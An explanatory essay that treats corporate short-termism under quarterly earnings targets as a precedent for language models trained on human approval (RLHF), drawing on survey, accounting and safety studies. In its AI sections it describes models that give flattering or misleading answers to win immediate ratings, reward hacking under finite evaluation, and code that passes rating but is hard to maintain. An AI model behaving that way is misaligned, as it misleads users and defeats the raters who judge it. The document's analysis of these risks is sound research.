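# Managerial short-termism under quarterly metrics as a precedent for AI trained on human approval

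## How quarterly reporting and approval training judge performance

Short-termism means giving up more value later than one gains now, because only present results are judged. Economists and accountants have studied it mainly in publicly traded companies. The shareholders who own such a company see little of its managers' work and judge it largely by the profit the company reports each quarter. A manager who needs a better figure this quarter can often get one by postponing research or a repair, and the company bears the cost years later.

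Some AI researchers describe a similar pressure on the language models behind chatbots. Developers adjust these models partly using people's ratings of their answers, and people mostly give those ratings before acting on the answers. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this focus on immediate preferences at the expense of longer-term consequences "alignment myopia".

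The same terms can describe both cases. The agent is the manager or AI model whose work is judged. The judge is the investors, board of directors, human rater, or program standing in for the rater whose verdict rewards or shapes the agent. The measure is the figure or verdict the judge relies on. A deferred loss is one that the agent's work causes but that appears only after the judge's verdict.

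### Quarterly earnings and the forecast

Investors usually quote a company's earnings, or profits, per share. Before each announcement, financial analysts publish forecasts of this figure. The average or median forecast, called the "consensus", becomes the earnings target, and the financial press compares the actual result with it within minutes. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, most of them chief financial officers. The executives thought that outsiders watch earnings more closely than cash flow. The main benchmarks they named were the analysts' consensus and the company's own earnings in the same quarter a year before.

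This attention affects company results. Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, plotted the gap between actual and forecast profit for 4,703 US companies from 2003 to 2018, about 30,000 yearly results. Many results fall at the forecast or just above it, and few fall just below. If luck alone decided whether a company met its forecast, narrow misses would be about as common as narrow hits. The data are annual, so they show pressure to meet forecasts in general and do not isolate the effect of quarterly announcements.

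The executives whom Graham and colleagues interviewed reasoned that missing a forecast by one cent matters because investors expect almost any company to be able to find a cent or two. Investors would therefore conclude that a company that missed had hidden trouble or, if its managers had steered analysts to that forecast, could not predict its own affairs. This is the executives' theory of what investors think, but share prices are consistent with it. In Terry's data, returns in the ten days around the announcement were about 4.4 percent higher for companies that just met the forecast than for those that just missed. Top managers at companies that just met it also had 3.6 percent higher pay, and their chance of leaving within the following year was 3.6 percentage points lower, against an average of 12.3 percent. Terry warns that none of this is causal evidence, since the two groups of companies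 may differ in other ways, but it does make the managers' fear of a miss look reasonable. When asked about their motives, executives put the share price, their careers and their reputations ahead of bonuses.

Accounting rules let a manager raise current profit by cutting research or maintenance. Under US rules, a company subtracts research spending from profit at once, though the benefit may come years later or never. It generally treats routine maintenance the same way, but it spreads the cost of a new machine over the years of use, as depreciation.

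An invented company has 100 million shares. Analysts expect it to earn 50 cents a share, or $50 million, for the quarter, but late in the quarter the finance department sees that profit will reach only $48 million. The company had planned to spend $30 million on research, which is 60 percent of the expected profit and close to the average ratio in Terry's sample. If the managers drop a $2 million research project, profit rises by $2 million (leaving tax aside) and the company reports its 50 cents. Cancelling a $2 million machine would have raised the quarter's profit by only $50,000, or a twentieth of a cent per share, because the machine's cost is spread over its ten-year life. If the project would have earned $5 million in three years' time, those earnings are worth about $3.8 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent, so the company has given up $3.8 million to save $2 million. An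 investor who reads the accounts closely can see that research spending fell, but not whether the managers dropped a good project or a bad one.

Boards know about this pressure and mostly allow it. Terry argues that they do so because managers enjoy the prestige of running large research programmes, and a target that is painful to miss limits their spending.

### Approval training, step by step

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. Approval training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes next.

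First, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used rapid comparisons of short pieces of behaviour, isolated from any later use. Long Ouyang and colleagues kept that structure in the method they described in 2022 for training language models. Their raters judged short texts, and nobody measured what happened when someone acted on an answer.

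Next, developers fit a reward model, a second program that predicts the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent, and if one scores a point higher, its chance rises to 73 percent. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

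Finally, developers adjust the language model to score higher. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit quirks of the reward model. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) describes this step as teaching the model to choose words early in a response that maximise the reward at its end. Training therefore accounts for how early words affect the rest of the answer, but not for anything that happens after the answer ends. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, but they have the same limit.

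Human approval now supplies only part of the training signal. Developers also run automatic tests, such as executing code a model has written or checking a sum against the known result, and they use other AI models as graders. In Constitutional AI, one method that uses AI graders, written principles replace many human preference judgments. Denton and colleagues point out that it still generally judges isolated outputs, so an AI grader can be as short-sighted as a human one. An automatic test may miss a good deal, such as whether anyone will be able to maintain the code next year, but it checks a fact and does not depend on anyone's approval. The comparison with managers therefore covers only the part of training that rests on approval, which is presumably larger for advice and conversation than for programming or mathematics.

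### The argument in five premises

Anyone who treats the corporate case as a precedent for AI is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The measure covers less time than the consequences of the work.
2. The agent can raise the measure at a later cost.
3. The judge cannot see that trade when giving the verdict.
4. The measure rewards the agent or shapes it.
5. Later losses do not return to correct the measure or the agent.

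If all five conditions hold, the agent has a steady incentive to do work that looks good when it is judged but causes more problems later. The argument does not show how strong this incentive is, and other forces may outweigh it.

In both settings, there is a gap between when performance is judged and when its full effects appear. A quarter lasts three months, while a research project takes several years. A rating arrives at the end of a conversation, while some effects of using AI build up over many conversations. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, which could not be detected from ratings of single answers. The gap can change, however. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses YouTube's 2016 recommender system as an example. That system picked each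 video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Each choice looked greedy, but repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results should move it towards choices that maximise watch time over the whole session. Its effective horizon is then the longest one in its metrics. The paper acknowledges that its model is simpler than real recommenders, but the example implies that a chatbot developer who included long-run outcomes in the measure would weaken both the first and last premises.

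Managers can raise the measure now in ways that hurt the company later, as the dropped project shows. For a language model, the equivalent would be an answer that pleases the rater but serves the user badly, such as one that agrees with a mistaken plan. Experiments are needed to establish whether training produces such answers.

Raters cannot see when an AI trades later benefit for immediate approval, because they rate its answers before acting on them. *RLHS* (2025) splits an encounter with an AI into a phase in which the user talks to the system and a phase in which the user acts on what it said. Feedback at the end of the first phase can reflect only the benefit the user expects, which the paper calls foresight value. The AI's own answers help form that expectation, so a misleading answer can raise its own rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to observe the difference with a browser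 extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Trust ratings changed, mostly downward. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but the result does show that immediate and later ratings can differ.

The "or" in the fourth premise covers an important difference. The measure affects a manager through pay, reputation and the risk of dismissal, and the manager decides how to respond, whereas training on the measure alters the AI model itself.

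Firms fit the last premise least neatly. The lost $5 million does show up as lower earnings in some quarter three years later, and a manager who is still there will have to answer for that quarter too. But by then the manager may have left, and it is hard to trace a weak quarter to one abandoned project. Denton and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI. Researchers can rarely attribute a long-run effect to a particular model behaviour, because so much else is going on in users' lives. The evidence they do gather appears after the model is finished and seldom influences how developers train the next one.

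### What has to carry over

A feature of the corporate case carries over if something in the AI case plays the same role in producing the result. One can test whether a feature needs a counterpart by asking if the result could occur without it. A manager could still skimp on research to please a private owner who looks only at this year's profit, so the AI case needs no counterpart to the share price. It does need a counterpart to the gap between when performance is judged and when its consequences appear, because the explanation fails without that gap.

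Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, sort features in much this way. They ask whether the reasons contracts between people leave things out also explain why designers give AI systems faulty reward functions (the rules that score behaviour in training). Several reasons transfer well: nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and some things are hard to measure. Others transfer less obviously, since people sometimes leave a term out of a contract to gain a bargaining advantage, and designers do not bargain with a machine over its rewards. The paper also gives an example of a feature that the AI case lacks. A worker paid to move boxes will walk around a vase in the path, though the contract never mentions vases, because law, custom and reputation fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

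Motive is the hardest feature to carry over from managers to AI. In economic models the agent is a person with desires of their own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes misalignment in AI entirely to missing information, since designers who could write down the correct reward could program it in. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (2025), Wei Jiang, a finance professor at Emory University, argues that fiduciary duties and pay incentives presume motives that one can influence or punish, and that AI systems have none in the usual sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more cautious, because once training has begun on a faulty reward, the system's goal differs from the designer's whatever the designer intended. The five premises don't mention motive, so the argument can survive the objection that AI systems lack it. But remedies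 that work on a manager's hopes and fears need a separate case before anyone applies them to a model.

General comparisons between AI and corporate governance are common. In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, Weitzel identifies the problem of aligning AI with its users as what corporate lawyers call agency costs, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law scholar Roberto Tallarita making a similar point. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of the work and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w be the true value of a quality, r the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered quality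 were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)w. Suppose two qualities each have a true value of 1, the evaluation gives a reward of 1 to the first and ignores the second, and λ is one half. The agent weights them 1 and 0.5. If the return to effort grows with its square root, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the first quality, although an even split would be best.

Usefulness a year from now could be the quality that the evaluation does not measure, although Wang and Huang discuss unmeasured quality in general and do not model time. Their claim that the distortion is inevitable also depends on their assumptions, above all that every evaluation leaves something out and that λ never falls to zero.

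There is much less published work on quarterly earnings in particular. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield come close when they remark that a social network that optimises for clicks may damage long-term engagement. Denton and colleagues take their precedent from recommender systems, not companies. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) comes closest, in a short passage that lists quarterly earnings and click-through rates as quantities that are easy to measure because they are short-term. It also cites Wells Fargo, a US bank that treated the number of products each customer held as a sign of a lasting relationship. The bank pressed its staff to sell more products to each customer, until employees had opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. A brief search turned up no work that compares quarterly earnings and approval training at length.

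## How managers cut research and delay projects to meet earnings targets

Studies of companies can test the first two premises of the argument. Few people dispute the first, that the measure covers less time than the consequences of the work. The second is that managers can raise the measure at a later cost. Economists have good evidence that managers cut spending to reach an earnings forecast, but much less evidence that the cuts cost companies more than they save, and they disagree about how much more.

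### Real cuts, accounting choices and fraud

Accountants call it real earnings management when a company changes what it does to move its reported profit. Finance chiefs described many such changes to Graham and colleagues. A company can postpone hiring, research, advertising or maintenance, or cut its travel budget. It can also persuade customers to order before the quarter ends, or announce a January price rise so that they buy in December.

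Accrual management shifts profit between quarters without changing operations. Companies record most sales before customers pay, so their accountants estimate how much will never be paid and subtract it from profit. Suppose the invented company that was $2 million short of its target had planned to subtract $6 million for unpaid bills. If its managers decide that $4 million is enough, the company reports its 50 cents a share and keeps the research project. If customers do fail to pay the full $6 million, the other $2 million comes off profit in a later quarter. Most of the executives Graham and colleagues interviewed said that managers at a growing company hope later profits will cover such reversals. Several had noticed that big write-offs often follow a change of management, because the new team can blame the old one.

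Graham and colleagues excluded from their questions any fraud, which breaks accounting rules, for instance by recording a sale that never took place. The practices executives admitted to were therefore legal.

Real earnings management is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good decision. If the invented company's project had been worth $1.5 million today instead of $3.8 million, the managers would have been right to drop it, and the quarter's profit would have risen by the same $2 million. Whether a cut is short-termist depends on what the forgone spending would have been worth, and usually only the managers have a good idea of that.

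### What executives said they would do

Researchers can get around this difficulty by asking the managers. In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 finance executives and distributed paper copies at a conference in New York. About one in ten of those approached replied, providing answers from 401 companies. Most of the published figures come from the 312 companies that the researchers could identify as publicly traded.

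The questionnaire asked executives which steps, all within the accounting rules, their company might take if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Eighty percent agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent that it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Fewer chose accounting methods. Forty percent agreed that their company might book revenue a quarter early where the rules allowed either date, 28 percent that it might draw on reserves set aside earlier, and 8 percent that it might change assumptions such as those behind pension costs.

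The 55 percent figure for delaying a project is better evidence of short-termism than the 80 percent figure for cutting discretionary spending, because only the question about delay included a loss. A company that trims its advertising for a month may lose nothing by it.

Another question asked how much value the company would give up to avoid uneven earnings. Some 78 percent would give up something: 52 percent a small amount, 24 percent a moderate amount and 2 percent a large one. The question did not mention forecasts, but the executives treated volatile earnings and missed forecasts as much the same problem. One executive described a company that made an unexpected gain of $400 million on a sale and bought financial contracts to spread it over ten quarters, at $40 million a quarter.

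One question described a project that would return 16 percent a year to a company whose cost of capital, the return its investors require, was 12 percent. The project would also take 10 cents off the current quarter's earnings per share, which analysts had forecast at $1.90. Executives gave the probability, in steps of 20 percentage points, that their company would go ahead at each of four levels of profit.

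| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

Executives' average probability of taking the same project fell by 21 points, to 59 percent, when taking it would make the company miss an earnings forecast it would otherwise meet. The 59 percent is an average of probabilities, although Graham and colleagues describe it as the share of executives who would take the project, and Terry writes that almost half would rather reject it than miss the forecast. In that scenario, 34 percent of executives put the chance of going ahead below one half, which is still a substantial minority, and a further 20 percent put it at only 60 percent.

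The average probability of taking the project was lowest in the last row, which surprised the researchers. A company already 50 cents below the forecast will miss it whatever it does, so its managers might as well take the project. Executives seem to dislike reporting lower profit in general, on top of any fear of missing the forecast, so studies limited to companies close to their forecasts would measure only part of the pressure.

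The project in the question offered a modest gain. If it paid out in full after one year, each $1 million invested would be worth about $1.04 million today, so refusing it would cost the company about $36,000. If it paid out after five years, refusing it would cost about $190,000. The executives' answers therefore show that many companies would give up clear gains, but not that they would give up very large ones.

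Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may not act as they claim in a survey. Some may have repeated what they learned in business school. The researchers suspect that their figures are a lower bound, because few people readily admit to destroying value. But in a press release from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Harvey suggested that the executives may have wanted to draw attention to a system they disliked. That could have led them to overstate the problem.

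The interviews in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) include a few actual cases. One prominent company had enough money for four very valuable long-term projects but took on only two, because its chief financial officer feared missing the next few quarters' targets. Fifteen of 20 interviewed executives thought that every company would or should make such choices, provided they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large. The paper also asserts that companies lose more value this way than they lost in the high-profile frauds of the period. Its survey cannot establish that, because executives described their sacrifices as small, moderate or large without putting sums on them.

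### Whether stricter accounting law pushed managers towards real cuts

The executives' reluctance to use accounting methods troubled the researchers, because so many earlier studies of earnings management had focused on those methods. One possible reason for the reluctance was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It required executives to certify their accounts and provided for criminal penalties. One executive feared that a zealous regulator might later treat even a proper accounting choice as manipulation. Another observed that auditors can question accounting policies but cannot easily challenge ordinary operating decisions.

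In their 2005 paper, Graham and colleagues suggested only that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have led executives to manage earnings through operating decisions rather than accounting ones. They added that executives may just find operating decisions easier to admit to. In the press release they went further and called their findings partly an unintended consequence of the law. But they had surveyed executives only once, after the law passed, so they could not observe a change. The preference may also be older than the law. They cite a 1990 survey in which Bruns and Merchant found that managers already considered operating decisions a more ethical way to manage earnings than accounting procedures.

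Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, estimated that accrual management rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. They also estimated that real earnings management declined before the law and rose significantly afterwards. This timing is consistent with managers switching from accrual management to real earnings management.

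This evidence doesn't prove that the law caused the switch. Most listed companies came under the new rules at about the same time, so there was no obvious group of unaffected companies to compare them with. The scandals, a recession and a fall in share prices also came in the same few years. Cohen and colleagues found that accrual management had grown alongside pay in shares and options, so changes in pay may explain part of the pattern. The estimates are also rough. Researchers usually predict a company's normal accruals or spending from figures such as its sales, and count the difference as earnings management. A company that cuts research for a good reason can therefore look as if it is manipulating its profit. Some later work, with other samples and more controls, has found that real earnings management also fell after the new rules.

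Companies also continued to manage earnings within the accounting rules. For *Earnings Quality* (2012), Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies in late 2011. The officers estimated that in any given period about 20 percent of companies manage earnings to misrepresent their performance without breaking the rules, and that the typical amount is about 10 percent of earnings per share. These were guesses about other companies, but chief financial officers are better placed than most people to make them.

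If managers did switch methods, the law caused harm that lawmakers presumably did not intend. An accrual adjustment distorts reported earnings and later reverses without changing the company's operations, whereas dropping a research project damages the company itself. Tighter policing of earnings reports could therefore have made the figures more accurate while pushing managers towards more harmful ways of meeting their targets.

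### Research spending around the forecast

Company accounts show what managers did but not why. If managers cut spending to meet a forecast, companies that just meet it should have unusually weak growth in spending that is deducted from profit immediately. Terry compared companies just above the forecast with companies just below it, adjusting for each company's average and for good and bad years.

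Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met the forecast. The gap was 3.5 points for selling and administrative costs, which include advertising. For buildings and equipment it was 2 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This pattern is consistent with managers trying to raise current profit, because cancelling a new machine adds little to that year's profit. If weak demand alone explained the difference, equipment spending would probably have shown a clear gap too.

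The size is also plausible. For the invented company, 4.4 percent of the $30 million research budget is about $1.3 million, or 1.3 cents a share, which is within the cent or two that executives think any company should be able to find.

Some of this gap might come from accountants moving costs between categories, so Terry also looked at patents, which they cannot reclassify. Over the following four years, growth in new patents was 23 percentage points lower at companies that had just met the forecast. The gap was in the same direction, but with weaker statistical support, when he weighted patents by their stock market value or by how often later patents cited them. The lower patent growth is the best evidence here that the effects of a cut outlast the period over which investors judge the company.

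Terry's warning that such comparisons are not causal evidence applies here too, because some managers can choose which side of the forecast they land on. In Terry's model, companies with good prospects have larger research budgets that are easier to trim, so they are more likely to land just above the forecast. In his simulations, the cuts and the drop in innovation are temporary, and those companies go on to earn higher revenue and profit. Someone who looked at their later performance could wrongly conclude that the cuts had been harmless.

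### Shares that are about to vest

A cleaner test needs a reason for managers to care about the current share price that is unrelated to the company's current prospects. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2012) uses these dates for such a test. Executives tend to sell around the vesting date, so the share price that quarter matters to them more than usual. Boards set the dates several years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities.

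When the amount of executives' equity due to vest in a quarter was larger by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), annualized growth in research and net capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of total assets. That is about $2 million a year for a company with $1 billion of assets, and 11 percent of the average ratio of investment to assets. In the same quarters, companies gave more optimistic earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts. This pattern is consistent with executives wanting a high share price when they sold.

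The design makes it much more credible that the executives' incentives caused the cuts, but it provides less evidence about whether the cuts were mistakes. Edmans (2019) argues in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even if researchers find that incentives cause an action, it is hard to show that the action erodes long-term value. An executive who is about to sell shares might cancel a good project to raise profit, but might also finally cancel a bad one.

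An experiment can show whether managers knowingly choose less valuable projects, because the researcher sets each project's value. Graham and colleagues cite one by Bhojraj and Libby, who found that managers about to issue shares chose the projects they thought would maximise short-term earnings, at the expense of total cash flow. At least some managers will therefore knowingly choose the less valuable project, but the experiment can't show how often they do so in their own companies, where the stakes are higher and other people check their decisions.

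### Cuts that may signal strength

Most of these studies assume that a research cut is either a waste or a correction. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, a working paper revised in June 2026, suggest that a cut can also inform investors. A company's share price might fall for a reason unconnected with its business. If only the managers know that the fall is temporary, investors have no reason to believe them when they say so. Cutting research raises reported profit. A company with lasting problems would find it harder to report the same profit, because it starts from weaker earnings and would have to cut more deeply. Investors can therefore treat the higher profit as a sign of health, even if they suspect how the managers produced it.

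To test this, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu needed share prices that fell for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. In September 2003, US regulators began to investigate several families of mutual funds for illegal trading practices. Savers withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. The researchers measured each company's exposure to this selling by the percentage of its shares that these funds held.

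Between 2000 and 2006, companies with greater exposure were more likely to meet or narrowly beat their forecasts by cutting research. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the likelihood of this by 16.4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 11.2 percent. Exposed companies that beat the forecast by more than three cents showed no such tendency. This fits the theory, because a company with clearly strong profits does not need to cut research to show that it is healthy. Among the more exposed companies, those that met their forecasts through research cuts had better share returns in the three days around the announcement. They also did better over the following twelve quarters than similar companies whose problems were more likely to be lasting.

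The result doesn't mean that the cuts were good for research. In the model, the company still invests less than it would if investors already knew the truth, and the gain comes from a more accurate share price. According to the theory, the companies that made the cuts were healthier from the start, so they may have earned better returns over twelve quarters in spite of the cuts. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require a comparison with equally healthy companies that left research alone.

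Aghamolla, Fang and Fu also find evidence of ordinary short-termism in the same data. In 2004 regulators required mutual funds to disclose their holdings quarterly instead of twice a year, which put fund managers under more frequent scrutiny. Companies whose shareholders included more of the affected funds were more likely to meet forecasts by cutting research, and the effect was stronger where exposure to the scandal was also high. The researchers conclude that concern for the current share price strengthens the incentive to signal. Their theory therefore adds signalling as a motive for cutting research, alongside short-termism. The scandal was also unusual, since most companies that narrowly meet a forecast have not just seen their share price fall because of someone else's misconduct.

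### How large the loss is

Even if managers often cut good projects, the total loss could be small. Terry estimates that loss with a model of the whole economy, in which the pressure to meet forecasts benefits the companies under it but harms everyone else.

The model builds on Terry's explanation of why boards allow the pressure, which is that it restrains managers who enjoy running large research programmes. To such a manager, the cost of one more dollar of research is

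perceived cost = 1 − b + p × m

where b is the manager's private benefit from spending the dollar, p is the penalty for missing the forecast, and m is how much the extra dollar raises the probability of a miss. Terry estimates b at about 0.09. Without a penalty, a dollar of research feels like 91 cents, and the manager will fund projects that are worth only 91 cents to the company. The penalty adds back about 2.4 cents on average, which brings the perceived cost to about 93 cents. Boards don't raise it all the way to a dollar, because a harsher penalty would also lead more managers near the forecast to cut good research.

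Terry then removes the penalty from the model and compares the two economies. Without the penalty, the average company is worth about 1.25 percent less because its managers overspend. That is a loss of $189 million for the average company in his data and $34 million for the median company. Economic growth, however, is 0.047 percentage points a year higher, which adds up to about 0.25 percent more output after five years. Welfare rises by the equivalent of a 1.1 percent increase in consumption. Companies lose value while society gains because research benefits people who did not pay for it. Other companies learn from it, and customers gain more from new products than they pay for them. Research spending can therefore be higher than is best for shareholders but still lower than is best for society.

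On this account, a manager who drops a good project to meet an earnings forecast harms the company, but the threat of missing forecasts benefits shareholders overall because it keeps other managers from wasting money. This goes against the popular view of short-termism, in which investor pressure harms companies.

The estimated gain to companies depends heavily on the assumption that boards choose the penalty that makes the company most valuable. Because boards in the model can also choose no penalty, the pressure cannot make companies worse off, and the estimation only determines the size of the gain. If real boards tolerate investor pressure because they can't prevent it, the pressure might reduce company value, and the model would not capture this loss. In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, managers face pressure of this kind and cut investment because share prices respond to current earnings.

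The size of the estimate also depends on modelling choices. Removing the pressure raises welfare and growth in every version of the model, but across a dozen variations the welfare gain ranges from 0.4 to 1.5 percent and the growth gain from 1.8 to 6 basis points. If managers know more than outsiders about the quality of particular projects, the effects are about half as large as in the main version. Growth in research is also much more closely correlated with growth in sales in the model (0.67) than in data from real companies (0.17).

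In Terry's model, the gap in research spending between companies just above and just below the earnings forecast is a poor measure of how much research is lost overall. Managers who can predict their profit precisely cut research only when they are close to the forecast, which produces a large gap. Managers who are less certain cut a little every quarter to be safe, which produces a smaller gap but a larger total loss of research.

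Other evidence on the size of the loss is thin. Aghamolla, Fang and Fu report that a 2022 paper by Edmans, Fang and Huang found modest long-run losses of value when managers distorted investment decisions out of concern for the current share price. They also cite a 2018 paper by Kaplan and call the debate unsettled, because large, convincingly designed studies have not shown big reductions in companies' long-term value. The executives' own answers are consistent with modest losses, since most of those who would sacrifice value for smooth earnings would sacrifice only a small amount. Small losses at most companies could still add up to a large total.

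Private companies should help show how much of the problem comes from the stock market, since they have no share price to defend. The survey by Graham and colleagues included 46 private companies, whose answers were much like those of public companies. Eighty-six percent said they might cut discretionary spending to reach a target, and 59 percent said they might delay a project. Eighty-six percent would give up some value for smoother earnings, compared with 78 percent of public companies. The sample is too small to reveal moderate differences, but it gives no sign that private companies are free of the problem. Some may have been preparing to go public. Others need to satisfy lenders, and the finance chief of one private company that relied on bank loans said it had to keep its earnings smooth so the bank would not become nervous.

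## Deferred maintenance and costs that may never appear

The executives who said they would cut research to meet an earnings target also said they would put off maintenance, which is harder for outsiders to judge. Investors can see when research spending falls. Some companies, such as airlines, also report maintenance separately, but most include it in broader categories such as cost of goods sold. Safety spending is just as hard to find because companies include it in selling, general and administrative expenses, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

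The harm from skipped maintenance is also harder to see. A company that drops a good research project will usually earn less within a few years. A company that skips an inspection may lose nothing, because the pipe was sound or because someone replaces it before it fails. Failure is unlikely, but it may come ten years later, and much of the harm may be spread across workers and neighbours who had no part in the decision. Code written by an AI model may cause similar harm if it works when someone rates it but is hard to maintain.

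Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) suggest in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies short of money may be especially likely to cut safety spending, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to evaluate.

### The arithmetic of a rare accident

Suppose a plant's managers can save $2 million a year by inspecting and repairing it less often, but this raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. The added risk has an expected cost of $4 million a year, twice the savings.

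| Over five years | Full maintenance | Reduced maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | none | $10 million |
| Expected cost of accidents | $5 million | $25 million |
| Chance of no accident | 99.5% | 97.5% |

Of 100 managers who made this cut, 97 or 98 would finish a five-year tenure with no accident and $10 million more profit than under full maintenance. A judge who looked only at results would rate nearly all of them above the managers who had kept up full maintenance.

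Even a judge who knows the odds learns little from five years without an accident. Suppose the judge knows every figure in the table and believes that half of all managers make the cut. After five years without an accident, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance that this manager made the cut at 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.995), or 49.5 percent, only half a percentage point below the starting estimate. An accident would be much stronger evidence and would raise the estimate to 83 percent. But accidents are rare, and if the judge dismissed every manager who had one, about one in six of those dismissed would be careful managers.

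Judges can do better by looking at many plants together. A company with 100 such plants would expect two or three accidents in five years if all its managers cut maintenance, and would probably have none if they all kept it up. The company can also count leaks and overdue inspections, which are much more common than explosions. This works only if someone collects the figures and acts on them.

The example also assumes that the company pays the full $1 billion. If it pays only $400 million, and injured workers and neighbours bear the rest, the cut adds $1.6 million a year to its expected costs and saves $2 million. Shareholders would then gain from the cut even over 50 years, so it would not strictly be short-termism. Preventing the cut would take regulation, or laws that make the company pay for more of the harm.

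### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Workplace injuries, unlike disasters, are common enough for most statistical studies. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used more than 35,000 yearly injury and illness records that US workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The records covered workplaces belonging to 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. Caskey and Ozel excluded financial companies, where few people get hurt, and regulated companies, whose operations already face outside oversight. They compared companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed them or beat them by more.

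Companies that just met the forecast had a median rate of 4.24 cases per 100 employees, about 15 percent higher than the 3.69 at the others. After allowing for other differences between the companies, the researchers found a gap of 5 to 15 percent, depending on the test. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the difference as roughly 12 percent.

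Two patterns in the data suggest how pressure to meet a forecast could lead to injuries. At companies that just met their forecast, a 10 percent rise in output per employee went with about 1 percent more injuries, compared with other companies, which fits faster work or longer hours. Injuries also rose as discretionary spending fell below its expected level, which fits cuts in training and supervision. The evidence is indirect because outsiders can't see what the companies spent on safety.

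Like Terry's comparisons around the forecast, this one is not causal evidence, but it is evidence against the explanation that busy, successful companies simply have more injuries. If that were the reason, injury rates should be highest at companies that beat the forecast by a wide margin, and they were not. UCLA Anderson Review also cites a 2020 study in which safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought companies and took them off the stock market. The companies no longer had forecasts to meet, but their new owners also wanted a clean safety record for when they sold them.

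The link between injuries and just meeting the forecast was weaker where injuries cost companies more. Among companies that just met the forecast, injury rates were 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance than in states with cheap insurance, and more than 6 percent lower where unions were strong. The link was also weaker at companies with large government contracts, since governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. This bears on the argument's fifth premise, that later losses do not lead to correction of the measure or the agent. Insurers raise a company's premiums after injuries, so the company does bear part of the loss, and managers seem to respond.

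Injuries happen sooner and more often than the accident in the example, so OSHA could count them every year. The study is therefore better evidence that managers under pressure shift harm onto workers than that they let the risk of a disaster build up.

Pollution also appears to rise under earnings pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies that just met forecasts released about 15 percent more toxic chemicals than companies that missed or beat them by a wide margin. In a 2021 study, state-owned companies in China reported higher toxic gas emissions when they were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Much of the harm presumably falls on people who own no shares in the companies.

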